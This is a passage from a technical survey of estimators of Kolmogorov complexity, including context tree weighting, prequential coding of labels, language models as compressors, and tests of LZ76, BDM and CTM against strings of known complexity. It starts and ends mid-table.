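| 2 | 3/4 (0.42) | 1/4 (2.00) | 1/2 (1.00) |
| 3 | 5/6 (0.26) | 1/2 (1.00) | 1/2 (1.00) |
| 4 | 7/8 (0.19) | 3/8 (1.42) | 3/4 (0.42) |
| 5 | 9/10 (0.15) | 1/2 (1.00) | 3/4 (0.42) |
| 6 | 11/12 (0.13) | 5/12 (1.26) | 5/6 (0.26) |
| 7 | 13/14 (0.11) | 1/2 (1.00) | 5/6 (0.26) |
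| 8 | 15/16 (0.09) | 7/16 (1.19) | 7/8 (0.19) |
| Total | 2.35 | 9.87 | 4.55 |

For the eight zeros, the final interval runs from 0 to 0.196. All numbers that begin with the binary digits 0.000 lie inside it, so the code is 000. Without context, the code for the alternating string is longer than the string itself, because the predictor repeatedly gives the higher probability to whichever bit has appeared more often so far, and then the other bit comes next. Predicting each bit from the one before it cuts the code length by more than half.

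The same calculation works for the 128-bit truth tables of functions of seven inputs.

| Function | No context | One bit back |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| AND of all inputs | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Copy of input 7 | 131.8 | 8.6 |
| Copy of input 1 | 131.8 | 15.6 |
| Parity | 131.8 | 123.9 |

Without context, the last three functions look like coin tosses because half of their outputs are ones. One bit of context is enough to compress the copying functions in the table, but it barely helps with parity, whose string switches between 0 and 1 about two thirds of the time. A longer context works better on parity. For example, the parity string never contains three equal bits in a row, so a 1 always follows 00. The gap between the two copying functions also comes from input order.

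### Context tree weighting

The right amount of context depends on the string, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the string must count the bits that specify this choice as part of the code length. Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, averages over all the choices instead.

With at most one bit of context there are two models, and CTW gives each a weight of 1/2. The probability of 01010101 is the average of 2^−9.87 and 2^−4.55, which gives a code length of 5.51 bits. For 00000000, the code length is 2.73 bits. In both cases CTW comes within one bit of the better model without requiring that model to be chosen in advance. Ruffini states the general rule that the code length from an average over models exceeds the best model's code length by at most −log2 of that model's weight.

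With longer contexts, CTW also considers models that look further back after some bits than after others. For example, a model may use one bit of context after a 1 and three bits after a 0. Let P_KT(s) be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that followed the context s, and let 0s and 1s be that context extended one bit further into the past. CTW computes

P(s) = ½ P_KT(s) + ½ P(0s) × P(1s)

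and sets P(s) = P_KT(s) for contexts of the maximum length. The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole string. There are 458,330 models with contexts of up to five bits, and the formula averages over all of them without listing them. It gives a model with more branches less weight, so a complicated dependence on the past has to save enough bits to justify itself.

Erturk and colleagues used contexts of up to 20 bits for strings of 200 bits and found that longer contexts hardly changed the result. They also found that the number of strings with CTW code length K grows roughly as 2^K, as it would for an ideal compressor, with unexplained spikes among the simpler strings.

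The code length of a short string still depends on the convention for its first bit, which has no context. Some programs treat the string as if certain bits came before it. For a predictor that looks one bit back, the code length of 01010101 is 3.74 bits if the assumed earlier bit is 1. It is 6.87 bits if the assumed bit is 0, because the first bit then breaks the pattern that the rest of the string follows. A study should use one convention throughout, as with the unfinished phrases of LZ76.

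### Coding labels when both sides have the images

CTW predicts each bit from the bits before it, which doesn't help with the labels of shuffled images. Estimating K(labels | inputs) for such data requires a predictor that also uses the images. A neural network can do this, but storing its weights would take far more bits than storing the labels.

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (1978) judges models by how briefly they let us describe data. The prequential code describes data without sending the model's weights. Its name is short for "predictive sequential" and comes from the statistician Philip Dawid (1984). For example, a sender who has images and labels and a receiver who has only the images first agree on a network, a training procedure and a random seed.

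1. The sender transmits the first few labels with a fixed code, at log2 C bits each for C classes.
2. Both sides train the network on those examples.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the network's predicted probabilities, and the receiver decodes them.
4. Both sides retrain on all the labels so far and repeat step 3 until no labels remain.

The sender and receiver always have identical networks, so the weights never have to be sent. The total code length is the sum of −log2 of the probability the network gave each label before training on it. If the labels follow a rule that the network learns from few examples, later labels take almost no bits. If the labels are random, each new one takes the full number of bits, even if the network has learned to repeat the earlier ones.

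To measure the complexity of a function that another network has learned, a researcher uses that network's outputs as the labels. This suits functions of images or text, whose inputs have no natural order, because the code uses the connection between each label and its input. The code length still depends on the order of the examples. If 500 cats come before 500 dogs, the predicting network trains only on cats at first and may predict the labels of the first dogs very badly.

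Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that random shuffling turns this dependence into noise that doesn't change the expected code length. They recommend using the same order in every experiment or averaging over several. An average over ten shuffles still gives an upper bound on K if 3.3 bits are added, because the shortest of the ten codes is no longer than the average and 3.3 bits are enough to identify its shuffle. An order chosen by looking at the labels can reveal them, so the code length must then include the bits needed to specify that order.

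The prequential code can also encode truth tables. A fully connected network with independent random weights treats its seven inputs alike, so if the examples come in random order, the seven functions that each copy one input have the same expected code length. CTW and K_LZ don't have this property.

### Code lengths for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the method to the training labels of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. They retrained their networks each time the number of known labels doubled, starting from eight for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-10.

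| Code for the labels | MNIST, 60,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code, log2 10 bits per label | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Variational code | 22,200 or 24,100 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential code | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |
| Prequential code with switching | 4,050 bits | 34,600 bits |

Storing the weights of a good CIFAR-10 network at 32 bits each would take more than 428 million bits. The variational code stores the weights only as precisely as necessary. Blier and Ollivier expected it to do well because its training directly minimises its code length, but the prequential code was about half as long on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST, where it used an average of 0.07 bits per label.

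With only a few examples, large networks make confident wrong predictions, so the labels take more bits to encode than with the fixed code. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed about 1,000 labels before it encoded new ones in fewer bits than the fixed code, and about 5,000 before its total code length came down to that of the fixed code. Switching reduces this excess by encoding each block with whichever of several models predicts it best, plus a few bits to identify the model. A truth table with 128 entries is too short for a network to make up for its early mistakes, so the measured complexity may reflect those mistakes more than the function.

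Blier and Ollivier point out that the counting argument also covers codes that use the images, so even these codes can almost never save more than a few bits on random labels. This limit still applies when a network fits such labels perfectly during training.

The bound on K(labels | inputs) has to include the length of the program that trains the network. A 5,000-byte training script would add 40,000 bits, about as many as the whole code for the CIFAR-10 labels. Researchers leave this constant out, as they do with file compressors.

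### Measuring what a network has learned

The total code length is the sum of the bits needed to encode randomness in the labels that training cannot remove and the extra bits needed because the network has not yet learned the rule. Several recent studies take the extra bits as the complexity of the learned model. In a plot of loss against the number of training examples, they are the area between the learning curve and its final level. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) estimates a model's complexity in this way.

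Donoway and colleagues call a version of it excess description length (EDL) and propose it as a measure of how much a language model learns when someone trains it further on a task:

EDL = Σ ℓi − n × L_test

Here ℓi is the loss on label i before the model trains on it, n is the number of labels, and L_test is the average loss on a new label after training. The sum and L_test are both easy to compute, the first from the losses on the first pass through the data and the second from a test set. Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish teaching a model something new, which should take many bits, from bringing out an ability it already had, which may take few.

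A low EDL can mean either that the function is simple or that the network learned nothing about it. For a constant function, both EDL and the total code length are near zero. For n labels from coin tosses, EDL is also near zero because L_test is about one bit per label, but the total is about n bits. Estimating K(labels | inputs) therefore requires the total code length.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used code lengths to predict which image feature a network will rely on. They labelled pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit is at least 5, and added a colour that matches the label in some of the pictures. In one setting, colour gives the right label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always does. Colour is easier to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label.

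The theory treats the network as choosing the feature with the lowest total cost for N training images:

total cost = (bits to learn the feature) + N × (bits per label that remain)

For example, if the shape took 2,000 bits more to learn than the colour, the shape would become the better choice at about 2,000 / 0.81 ≈ 2,470 images. To estimate the first term, Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature but one, so that only that feature could predict the label, and measured the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They then trained networks on the original images with different values of N and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to the other.

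In another setting, 15% of the labels disagree with the digit, and each image carries one of 100 small binary patterns. A network that memorises which patterns go with which colour rule can predict every label. These associations take many bits to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will use the digits first and the patterns only when there is enough data. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only one feature at a time.

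The subtraction behind these estimates is a heuristic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) justifies it by noting that K(model) equals K(data and model) minus K(data given the model), up to small terms, but says the method is not rigorous. Like a difference between compressed file sizes, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Blier and Ollivier had argued only informally that the prequential code "contains" a description of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) addresses this claim by proving that the excess code length is an upper bound on the description length of the network's parameters, in a code based on how likely the training algorithm is to produce those parameters from the given inputs. The theorem gives the subtraction a firmer justification, but the code depends on the training algorithm.

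### Pretrained language models as compressors

A language model already outputs a probability for each possible next token, so it needs only an arithmetic coder to become a compressor. Training minimises the average code length per token, −log2 p, over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the connection between prediction and compression from Shannon's work in 1948 to text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999 and the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006.

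Delétang and colleagues used the language models Llama 2 (2023) and Chinchilla (2022) to compress files of one gigabyte each. They also trained small networks from scratch on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, first excluding the model's weights and then including them at 16 bits each.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Random data | Wikipedia, with weights |
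|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 103.2 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

The large models compressed photographs better than LZMA2, although their training data was mostly text. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, since the models can adapt to patterns earlier in the sequence without changing their weights. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the photographs.

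*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also compresses outside text with pretrained models, and relates the models' code lengths to their scores on ability tests. This is evidence that code length measures something about the model, but whether it measures the complexity of a string is a separate question.

The main obstacle to bounding K(x) with a language model is the size of its weights. A code length that leaves them out bounds only K(x | model), the complexity of the string given the model. The weights of Llama 2 take up 14 gigabytes. If its savings over LZMA2 stayed the same on more text, it would need to compress about 100 gigabytes before its total size, including the weights, was smaller than LZMA2's. Chinchilla would need nearly a terabyte. No researcher has that many outputs from a network of interest, so the bound on K(x) is useless. Training a network from scratch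 on the string avoids the problem, because the decoder then needs only the training program. Delétang and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation for large models, since the decoder has to repeat all the training.

A string that the model has memorised also looks simple. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so part of its advantage on Wikipedia text may come from memorisation. A model that has memorised the digits of π correctly assigns them a low complexity, but only because they were in its training data, not because it has found the short program that generates them. If a model had memorised a published table of random digits, it would assign a low complexity to a string that almost certainly has no short program, although K(x | model) would be low.

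Tokenisation also affects the code length. Delétang and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same Wikipedia text, split losslessly into either single characters or tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000. The larger vocabulary reduced the compressed size from 22.9% to 19.3% of the original for a network with 200,000 weights, but increased it from 6.4% to 9.0% for one with 38 million. The code is also longer than necessary when several token sequences spell the same text, because a code that encodes only one of them leaves the probability assigned to the others unused.

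Binary strings have the same alignment problem as bytes. Suppose a tokeniser groups digits in threes. The string for the function that copies its fifth input repeats every eight bits, but the tokens repeat only every 24 bits. The model must also infer from context that only zeros and ones will appear, which adds bits to the start of the code. For a 128-bit truth table, CTW is a better choice because it assumes a binary alphabet and has a tiny decoder.

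Language models are more useful for coding a network's answers to questions. The code length for K(answers | questions) is the sum of −log₂ p over all the questions, where p is the probability the model gives to the network's answer after seeing the question. If p is 0.9 for every answer, 1,000 answers take about 152 bits. Gzip may compress the same answers no better than coin tosses, because it can't use the questions.

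For generated text, the model being studied can differ from the model that does the coding, and even using the same model for both does not give K(x | model). Suppose a model always picks its most probable next token, which typically has probability 1/2. Coding 1,000 tokens then takes about 1,000 bits, but anyone with the model can reproduce the text from the prompt, the picking rule and the number of tokens.

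### A network as the judge of networks

Using a neural network to estimate complexity risks circularity in studies of simplicity bias, which test whether networks favour simple functions. If a function counts as simple when a network learns it quickly, such a study may find a bias towards simplicity only because the measure has the same bias.

Suppose an idealised learner knows that a function copies one of seven input bits and gives each possibility a probability of 1/7. The true function copies bit 1. If the first example is 1000000, the learner gives its label, 1, a probability of 1/7, so encoding the label takes log2 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. All later labels take no bits, because only one function still fits. If the examples instead begin with the six strings that have a single 1 in another position, each label is 0 and rules out one function. These labels take log2(7/6), log2(6/5) and so on up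 to log2(2/1) bits, which again add up to log2 7.

The same cancellation happens for any learner that starts with a probability P(f) for each function and discards the functions that contradict the labels. Its total code length for the truth table of f is exactly −log2 P(f), whatever the order of the labels. If P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, a plot of log2 P(f) against this code length is a straight line with slope −1. A network that favoured parity and other functions that are hard for K_LZ would give the same line, so the plot cannot test whether the network has a bias towards simplicity.

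Ordinary training doesn't average over functions exactly, but its code lengths depend on the learner in a similar way. Parity has a short program, yet a network that does worse than chance on the entries it hasn't seen would need more than one bit per entry on average to encode them. By this measure parity is as complex as a random function. Marty and colleagues write that a simple model is one the learner can learn from few samples, and that the learner may contain prior knowledge of the task. They add that pretraining lowers the description length of some functions. The Kolmogorov complexities of those functions stay the same.

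They used the same kind of network, a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, to measure both the learning curve for each feature and the choice between features. Their correlation of 0.976 is good evidence that learning curves for single features predict what such networks do when several features compete, but it gives no independent evidence that the preferred features have low Kolmogorov complexity.

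Circularity does not invalidate the upper bound. If a short program defines the network and its training, and the resulting code for a truth table is short, then the table has low complexity whatever biases the network has. A predictor built to favour one truth table generated by coin tosses would give that table a very short code, but the predictor's program would have to contain the table. A standard architecture with random initial weights can contain little such information, but a pretrained model with billions of weights can contain a great deal.

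A high code length from a network is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the function is hard for networks to learn. It helps to compare with a predictor that has a different kind of bias. CTW doesn't involve a neural network, so if functions that networks favour also have short CTW codes, the agreement cannot come from a shared architecture. No such simple predictor is available for images, because estimating K(labels | images) requires a model that can recognise what the images show. Researchers can compare several architectures and keep the shortest code, as Blier and Ollivier did with five networks and training procedures on CIFAR-10. This tightens the bound, but the models compared are all neural networks and may share the same bias.

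## Testing estimators against strings of known complexity

Comparing several estimators shows how far they agree, but not whether any of them is right. The obvious test is to run them on strings of known Kolmogorov complexity. K is uncomputable, so researchers have no exact list of such strings, but they can build strings whose complexity they know roughly. The output of a short program has low complexity, because the program's length is an upper bound. By the counting argument, a string of 128 coin tosses has a complexity of at least 118 bits with a probability above 99.9%. For messages from a source with known probabilities, the average complexity equals the source's entropy up to a constant.

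No set of test strings can prove an estimator accurate in general. According to Vitányi, for any step limit and any error margin, the step-limited search through all programs described earlier overestimates the complexity of infinitely many strings by more than that margin. He also describes an algorithm that takes any string of n bits and computes a list of roughly n² candidates, at least one of which must be a program for the string whose length is within a constant of the shortest. For 128 bits, the list has about 16,000 candidates, up to an unknown factor, but the algorithm cannot tell which candidate is the right one.

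Researchers can test an estimator for several properties. Its value, plus a constant, should be an upper bound on K. It should match the entropy rate of a known source and rank simple strings below complex ones. It should also change little when the string changes in a way that hardly affects K.

### Upper bounds

A file compressor can be tested by decompressing the file and comparing the result with the original. A strict upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity also includes the length of the decompressor. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews with bzip2, and the compressed file and decompression program together took 393.2 MB. After they shuffled the data, the total was 836.7 MB, and the decompressor accounts for little of either total.

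An estimator that produces no file can still fail a counting test. Fewer than 2^(k+1) strings have a program of k bits or less, so if far more strings than that score k or less, the score is not an upper bound on K. BDM, which adds up table values for short blocks, fails this test on long strings. For example, the blocks 010101010101 and 101010101010 each have a value of 26.99 bits. A string made of 100 such blocks, in any order, has a BDM of at most

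2 × 26.99 + 2 × log2 50 ≈ 65.3 bits

There are 2^100 strings of 100 blocks in which each block is one of two fixed patterns. BDM is at most 65 bits for these strings, but there are fewer than 2^66 programs of 65 bits or less, so BDM is too low for almost all of them. Going from 100 to 200 blocks squares the number of strings but raises the maximum BDM by only two bits, so no additive constant can correct the error.

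For these strings, BDM is neither an upper bound nor a code length, although Zenil calls it a "candidate upper bound" and Erturk and colleagues treat all the measures they compare, including BDM, as code lengths.

Context tree weighting (CTW) must pass the counting test because it assigns each string a probability and the probabilities add up to 1. LZ76 has no such guarantee, but Erturk and colleagues found that for strings of 64 to 640 bits, the number of strings with an LZ76 complexity of K grows roughly as 2^K, as it would for an ideal compressor. This result shows no sign of a gross failure at the lengths of truth tables.

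### Sources with a known entropy rate

A Markov source chooses each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols just before it. For example, a source that repeats its last bit with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1 has an entropy rate of 0.469 bits per symbol. A 128-bit string from this source therefore contains 60.6 bits of information on average, one for the first symbol and 0.469 for each of the rest. Counting only the zeros and ones would miss this structure, because both are equally common in the long run.

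The maximum error of CTW can be calculated in advance. The Krichevsky-Trofimov counting rule uses at most ½ log2 m + 1 bits more than the ideal code for a context that occurs m times. This source has two contexts, which occur about 64 times each, so each adds at most 4 bits. When CTW also considers longer contexts, it gives the right model a weight of 1/8, which adds 3 bits. The average estimate is therefore at most about 72 bits, or 0.56 bits per symbol instead of 0.47. At 100,000 symbols, the same bound on the total excess is about 21 bits, which is negligible.

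LZ76 has no comparable allowance. In simulations by Estevez-Rams and colleagues, its errors at 100,000 symbols ranged from −8.5% to +12.5%. For all of these estimators, published tests on strings from Markov sources that are only as long as a truth table are hard to find.

Passing such a test shows that an estimator works for sources of that kind. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), standard compressors should give reasonable estimates if the system under study has only the computing power of a finite-state machine, but not if it is much more powerful or produces many pseudorandom patterns. Vitányi cites a 2014 theorem by Bloem and colleagues that makes this precise. If the data come from a known class of models, a computable function approximates K, and the probability that its error exceeds k bits falls exponentially with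 k. Applying the theorem to truth tables would require a class of models that covers what networks compute, and Vitányi notes that the theorem's analysis does not provide concrete classes.

### Outputs of small machines

Small Turing machines provide many strings with known programs. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) compared instruction counts with values from the coding theorem method (CTM) in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*. They ran 2.8 trillion random five-state machines and found the smallest number of instructions for each of 99,584 strings. The correlation between this number and the CTM value was 0.83, or 0.81 after controlling for string length.

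CTM's correlation with the running time of the smallest machine was 0.41, but it fell to −0.06 after controlling for length, so CTM does not simply reflect how long the machines run.

The agreement with instruction counts is not an independent check, however, because the way the method counts machines largely guarantees it, as explained earlier.

Changing the machines is a better test only if the new machines are really different. In their 2012 work on two-dimensional complexity, Zenil and colleagues compared four-state machines that move along a tape with four-state machines that move over a grid. On the 1,832 strings that the tape machines produced, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.9982. This is weak evidence that the choice of machine doesn't matter, because the correlation follows almost entirely from the design. To print a single row, a grid machine must never move up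 or down, so a tape machine could have every instruction it uses. The only difference is in the unused instructions, each of which has 34 options on a grid machine and 18 on a tape machine. A string's frequencies under the two kinds of machine therefore add up the same behaviours with different weights.

In the same work, Zenil and colleagues compared CTM with a file compressor on pictures generated by cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and an eight-bit table gives its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran 128 of these rules for 90 steps, starting from one black cell, and drew each run as a picture with one row per step. They estimated each picture's complexity by cutting it into 3 × 3 blocks and adding up the blocks' CTM values. These estimates had a correlation of 0.83 and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the pictures'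 compressed sizes.

They present this as support for CTM but acknowledge that the estimates are large. The block method's estimates range from 500 to 50,000 bits per picture. But a program that simulates any rule can print any of these pictures given the eight bits of its rule. The K of each picture is therefore at most the length of that program plus eight bits, so the pictures' K values do not differ by tens of thousands of bits. CTM and the compressor agree because both respond to local irregularity, and both are wrong in the same way on these pictures.

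Soler-Toscano and colleagues also tested how many halting machines the 500-step limit misses. They ran 12.3 billion random machines for up to 5,000 steps, and 50 halted after step 500, or about 1.8 in 100 million of those that halted. This share is tiny, but the rarest strings in the table have a frequency of about 1 in a billion, so the missing machines could change the estimates for those strings. An exponential curve they fitted to the running times puts the missing share at 6 × 10^−173, which is inconsistent with the 50 late halts.

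### Compressing strings that CTM groups together

The section on file compressors mentioned that Zenil and colleagues tested CTM by compressing many short strings together. They took all the strings of 10 to 15 bits that five-state machines print, which include fewer than half of the strings of 15 bits. For each length, they then did the following:

1. Sort the strings by CTM value and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
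2. Make 100 files from each group, each with 100 randomly chosen strings in random order.
3. Replace the zeros and ones of each string with two symbols that no other string in the file uses. Each symbol is a pair of letters, such as "ab".
4. Compress all 6,000 files with Deflate, the method behind gzip.

The third step keeps the compressor from using similarities between strings. Without it, the file size would depend on how much the 100 strings have in common as well as how regular each one is.

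Files from groups with higher CTM values were larger after compression at every length except 15 bits. Zenil and colleagues attribute this exception to the missing strings, which are probably the most complex ones of that length. Tests with gzip and bzip2 gave similar results. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the test validates both CTM and compression.

Two estimators can validate each other only if their errors would have different causes. CTM depends on a particular family of small machines, while Deflate depends on repeats and symbol frequencies. If both give a string a low complexity estimate, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of either. The test therefore supports CTM for strings with obvious repeats, such as 010101010101, although few people would doubt that these are simple.

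The main reason for using CTM is that it might detect regularities that compressors miss, but this test cannot show whether it does. For example, CTM gives the string 011010011001 a lower value than most irregular strings. The compressor does not, and the difference counts against CTM whichever is correct. The test also measures agreement on averages over 100 strings, so individual strings could be badly misplaced without affecting the trend.

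### Expression trees and repeated patterns

Goldblum and colleagues avoided choosing between imperfect estimators by generating sequences from a small language of their own. Its expressions combine the number 2 and the position i in the sequence by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They listed all expressions up to a fixed depth and defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest code for an expression that generates it.

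The language is so limited that a computer can find the shortest expression, which is impossible for programs in general. The length of that expression plus the length of a program that evaluates expressions is an upper bound on K. The bound may be far from tight, since a sequence that needs a long expression could have a short program of another kind.

They then measured the probability that GPT-3 models give to the first 30 digits of each sequence. On average, the probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the much smaller ones. A higher probability means a shorter code, so the models' code lengths also rank groups of sequences correctly on average. GPT-3's training text probably contained many of the simplest sequences, such as the even numbers, so memorization may explain part of the effect.

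Goldblum and colleagues used an even simpler measure for language models with random weights. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. They generated a million strings of ten binary tokens with GPT-2 networks, drawing new random weights for each string. This was enough for most of the 1,024 possible strings to appear many times. Strings with a short pattern had exponentially higher probabilities than the others.

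They also generated 100,000 strings of 100 tokens from each model and compared the average complexities.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, random weights | 97.99 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

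Goldblum and colleagues almost certainly used the least period of a string as their measure, which is the smallest distance p such that any two symbols p places apart are equal. *Periods and borders of random words* (Holub and Shallit, 2015) shows that the least period of a random binary string of n symbols averages about n − 1.641. For n = 100 this is 98.36, the table's value for random strings.

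The least period plus about seven bits to state the pattern's length is an upper bound on K for these strings, up to a constant. The averages for trained models are therefore strong evidence that these models often produce simple strings. But a high least period is very weak evidence that a string is complex. The string for the AND of seven inputs, 127 zeros followed by a 1, has a least period of 128, the highest possible value. The function that copies its first input also gets 128, while the function that copies its last input gets 2.

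The evidence for random weights is much weaker at 100 tokens. The difference from uniform strings is only about 0.36, though it is highly significant because the samples are so large. A similar difference would arise if one token were slightly more common than the others, since the end of a string would then match its beginning a little more often. The result at ten tokens is clearer, but it shows a preference for repetition, which is only one kind of simplicity.

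### Sampling the rare simple strings

A more thorough way to compare estimators is to run them on strings of every complexity, from constant to random. Uniform sampling cannot do this because it almost never produces a simple string. Erturk and colleagues solved the problem by adapting a method for counting the RNA sequences that fold into a given shape. To find out how many strings have each LZ76 complexity, for example, it works as follows:

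1. Choose a series of complexity thresholds, with the highest one large enough to include every string.
2. Keep one string for each threshold. At every step, flip a random bit in each string, and undo the flip if it takes the string above its threshold.
3. If a string also meets the next lower threshold, swap it with the string kept there.
4. Estimate the share of strings under one threshold that also meet the next lower one, from how often this happens. Multiply the shares to get the size of each set.

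Multiplying the shares makes it possible to estimate how rare very simple strings are. If one in eight of the strings under each threshold also meets the next lower one, ten thresholds reach strings that make up about one in a billion, although no single share is hard to measure. The swaps are necessary because simple strings can differ in many bits. The strings of all zeros and all ones are the two simplest under LZ76, but any path between them that flips one bit at a time passes through more complex strings.

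The researchers checked the method against exact counts for all 2^30 (about a billion) 30-bit strings under LZ76, LZ78 and CTW. They did ten runs each of 10,000, 100,000 and one million steps. The estimates matched the exact distributions over the whole range, and the errors shrank with longer runs. The largest errors were in the rarest groups, some of which contain only about one in 100 million strings. The researchers did not include BDM in this check.

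This confirms that the method samples correctly, but it doesn't test whether LZ76 or CTW is close to K. For strings of 200 bits, exact counts are impossible for most measures, but the researchers could still check LZ78 because a fast algorithm computes its exact distribution. The sampled distribution followed it closely except for the simplest strings. The researchers prove that the estimates converge with enough steps, but they cannot say in advance how many are needed.

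The earlier bit-flip test of LZ76 and LZ78 used this method to weight each complexity level of 200-bit strings equally. The table extends the test to five estimators and gives the average change in each after one flip, with each estimator rescaled to run from 0 to 200. Block entropy is the entropy of the ten-bit windows in a string, rescaled to the length of the string.

| Estimator | All strings equally likely | All complexity levels equally likely |
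|---|---|---|
| LZ78 | 3.0 | 35 |
| BDM | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| LZ76 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| CTW | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| Block entropy | 0.53 | 4.0 |

All five estimators are more sensitive in the second column, and their ranking changes. BDM looks more stable than LZ76 when every string is equally likely, but less stable when every level has equal weight.

A smaller number is not always better, because K itself can change by up to about log2 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, the number of bits needed to specify the flipped position. For a constant string, K rises by nearly this amount after a typical flip, so a perfect estimator would not have a value near zero in the second column. An estimator that gave every string the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. The test shows the weakness of LZ78 noted earlier, but it cannot show which of LZ76, CTW and BDM is best.

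The experiment also tests plain LZ76 rather than K_LZ, which averages the forward and backward counts. Erturk and colleagues report that their sampling converged faster with the averaged version and suggest that it may be less sensitive, but they do not give a figure.

### Agreement across the whole range

Erturk and colleagues also compared estimators in pairs. They sampled 100,000 strings evenly across the levels of one estimator, scored them with the other, and then did the reverse. Both directions are necessary because one estimator may detect a pattern that the other misses. Sampling by the first will then produce strings with that pattern, which the second rates as complex. Sampling by the second will rarely produce them, because strings that both estimators rate as complex vastly outnumber them.

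The close agreement between LZ76 and CTW held in both directions, except among the most complex strings, where LZ76 scores were more spread out. Somewhat surprisingly, LZ76 agreed better with CTW, which averages over predictive models, than with LZ78, which counts phrases as LZ76 does.

LZ78 and BDM each rated many strings as complex that the other rated as simple. LZ76 and BDM disagreed mostly on strings that BDM rated as complex and LZ76 rated as simple. For example, a 200-bit string that repeats 00101 has four LZ76 phrases, or about 31 bits. BDM cuts the string into 12-bit blocks that start at different points in the pattern, so it counts five distinct blocks and gives a score of at least 136, compared with about 30 for a constant string of the same length.

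Across 10,000 strings of 200 bits, sampled evenly over BDM's range, the number of distinct 12-bit blocks accounted for 99.8% of the variation in BDM (R² = 0.998). Each new block adds between about 25.6 and 37.5 bits, while all the repeats of a block together add at most four. The trillions of Turing machines behind the table therefore have very little effect on how BDM ranks 200-bit strings across the full range. They matter more when strings have the same number of distinct blocks, as most irregular truth tables do.

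This dependence on blocks also shows up in the number of strings at each BDM value, which rises and falls in a series of bumps instead of growing steadily. The version with overlapping blocks has no bumps, but the number of strings drops by a factor of about 10,000 at one point near the simple end of its scale. Erturk and colleagues can't fully explain this drop.

All of these comparisons measure how well estimators agree with each other, not how close they are to K. The samples give equal weight to each complexity level, but the estimator itself defines the levels, so a string that LZ76 wrongly rates as complex is grouped with the random strings. The pseudorandom generator described earlier can produce at most 2^32 strings of 200 bits, one per seed, and nearly all of them would fall in levels that contain more than 2^180 others, so in practice a sample would never include one. If it did,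 LZ76 and CTW would probably both rate the string as complex, which would count as agreement. Both methods exploit the way recent symbols predict the next one, so we should expect them to miss the same strings.

Researchers therefore have to test pseudorandom strings separately. K_LZ fails on the generator and on the binary digits of π, as the section on short strings showed. Zenil reports that BDM does better on π, with values that are below the maximum and decrease as the string grows. This could happen even if BDM detects nothing about π, because there are only 4,096 possible 12-bit blocks and long strings repeat them. If we cut 12,000 coin tosses into 1,000 blocks, about 887 of them will be distinct on average. A string with 1,000 distinct blocks would have a higher BDM, so even coin tosses score about 11% below the maximum at this length, and longer strings of tosses score lower still.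 A useful test would compare π with coin tosses of the same length.

### Results by estimator

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. "None found" means that a published result is missing or hard to find, though someone may have run the test. The bit-flip column weights each complexity level equally and uses the rescaled values.

| Estimator | Upper bound on K, up to a constant | Known entropy rate | Ranking of strings with known programs | Pseudorandom strings | One bit flip at 200 bits |
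|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ76 and K_LZ | No guarantee, no gross failure up to 640 bits | Errors of up to 12.5% at 100,000 symbols | None found | Failed | Passed (6.6, for LZ76) |
| LZ78 | Holds for the compressed file | Correct in the limit, no short-string test found | None found | None found | Failed (35) |
| gzip and Deflate | Passed | Passed on random bytes | Failed on cellular automata | None found | None found |
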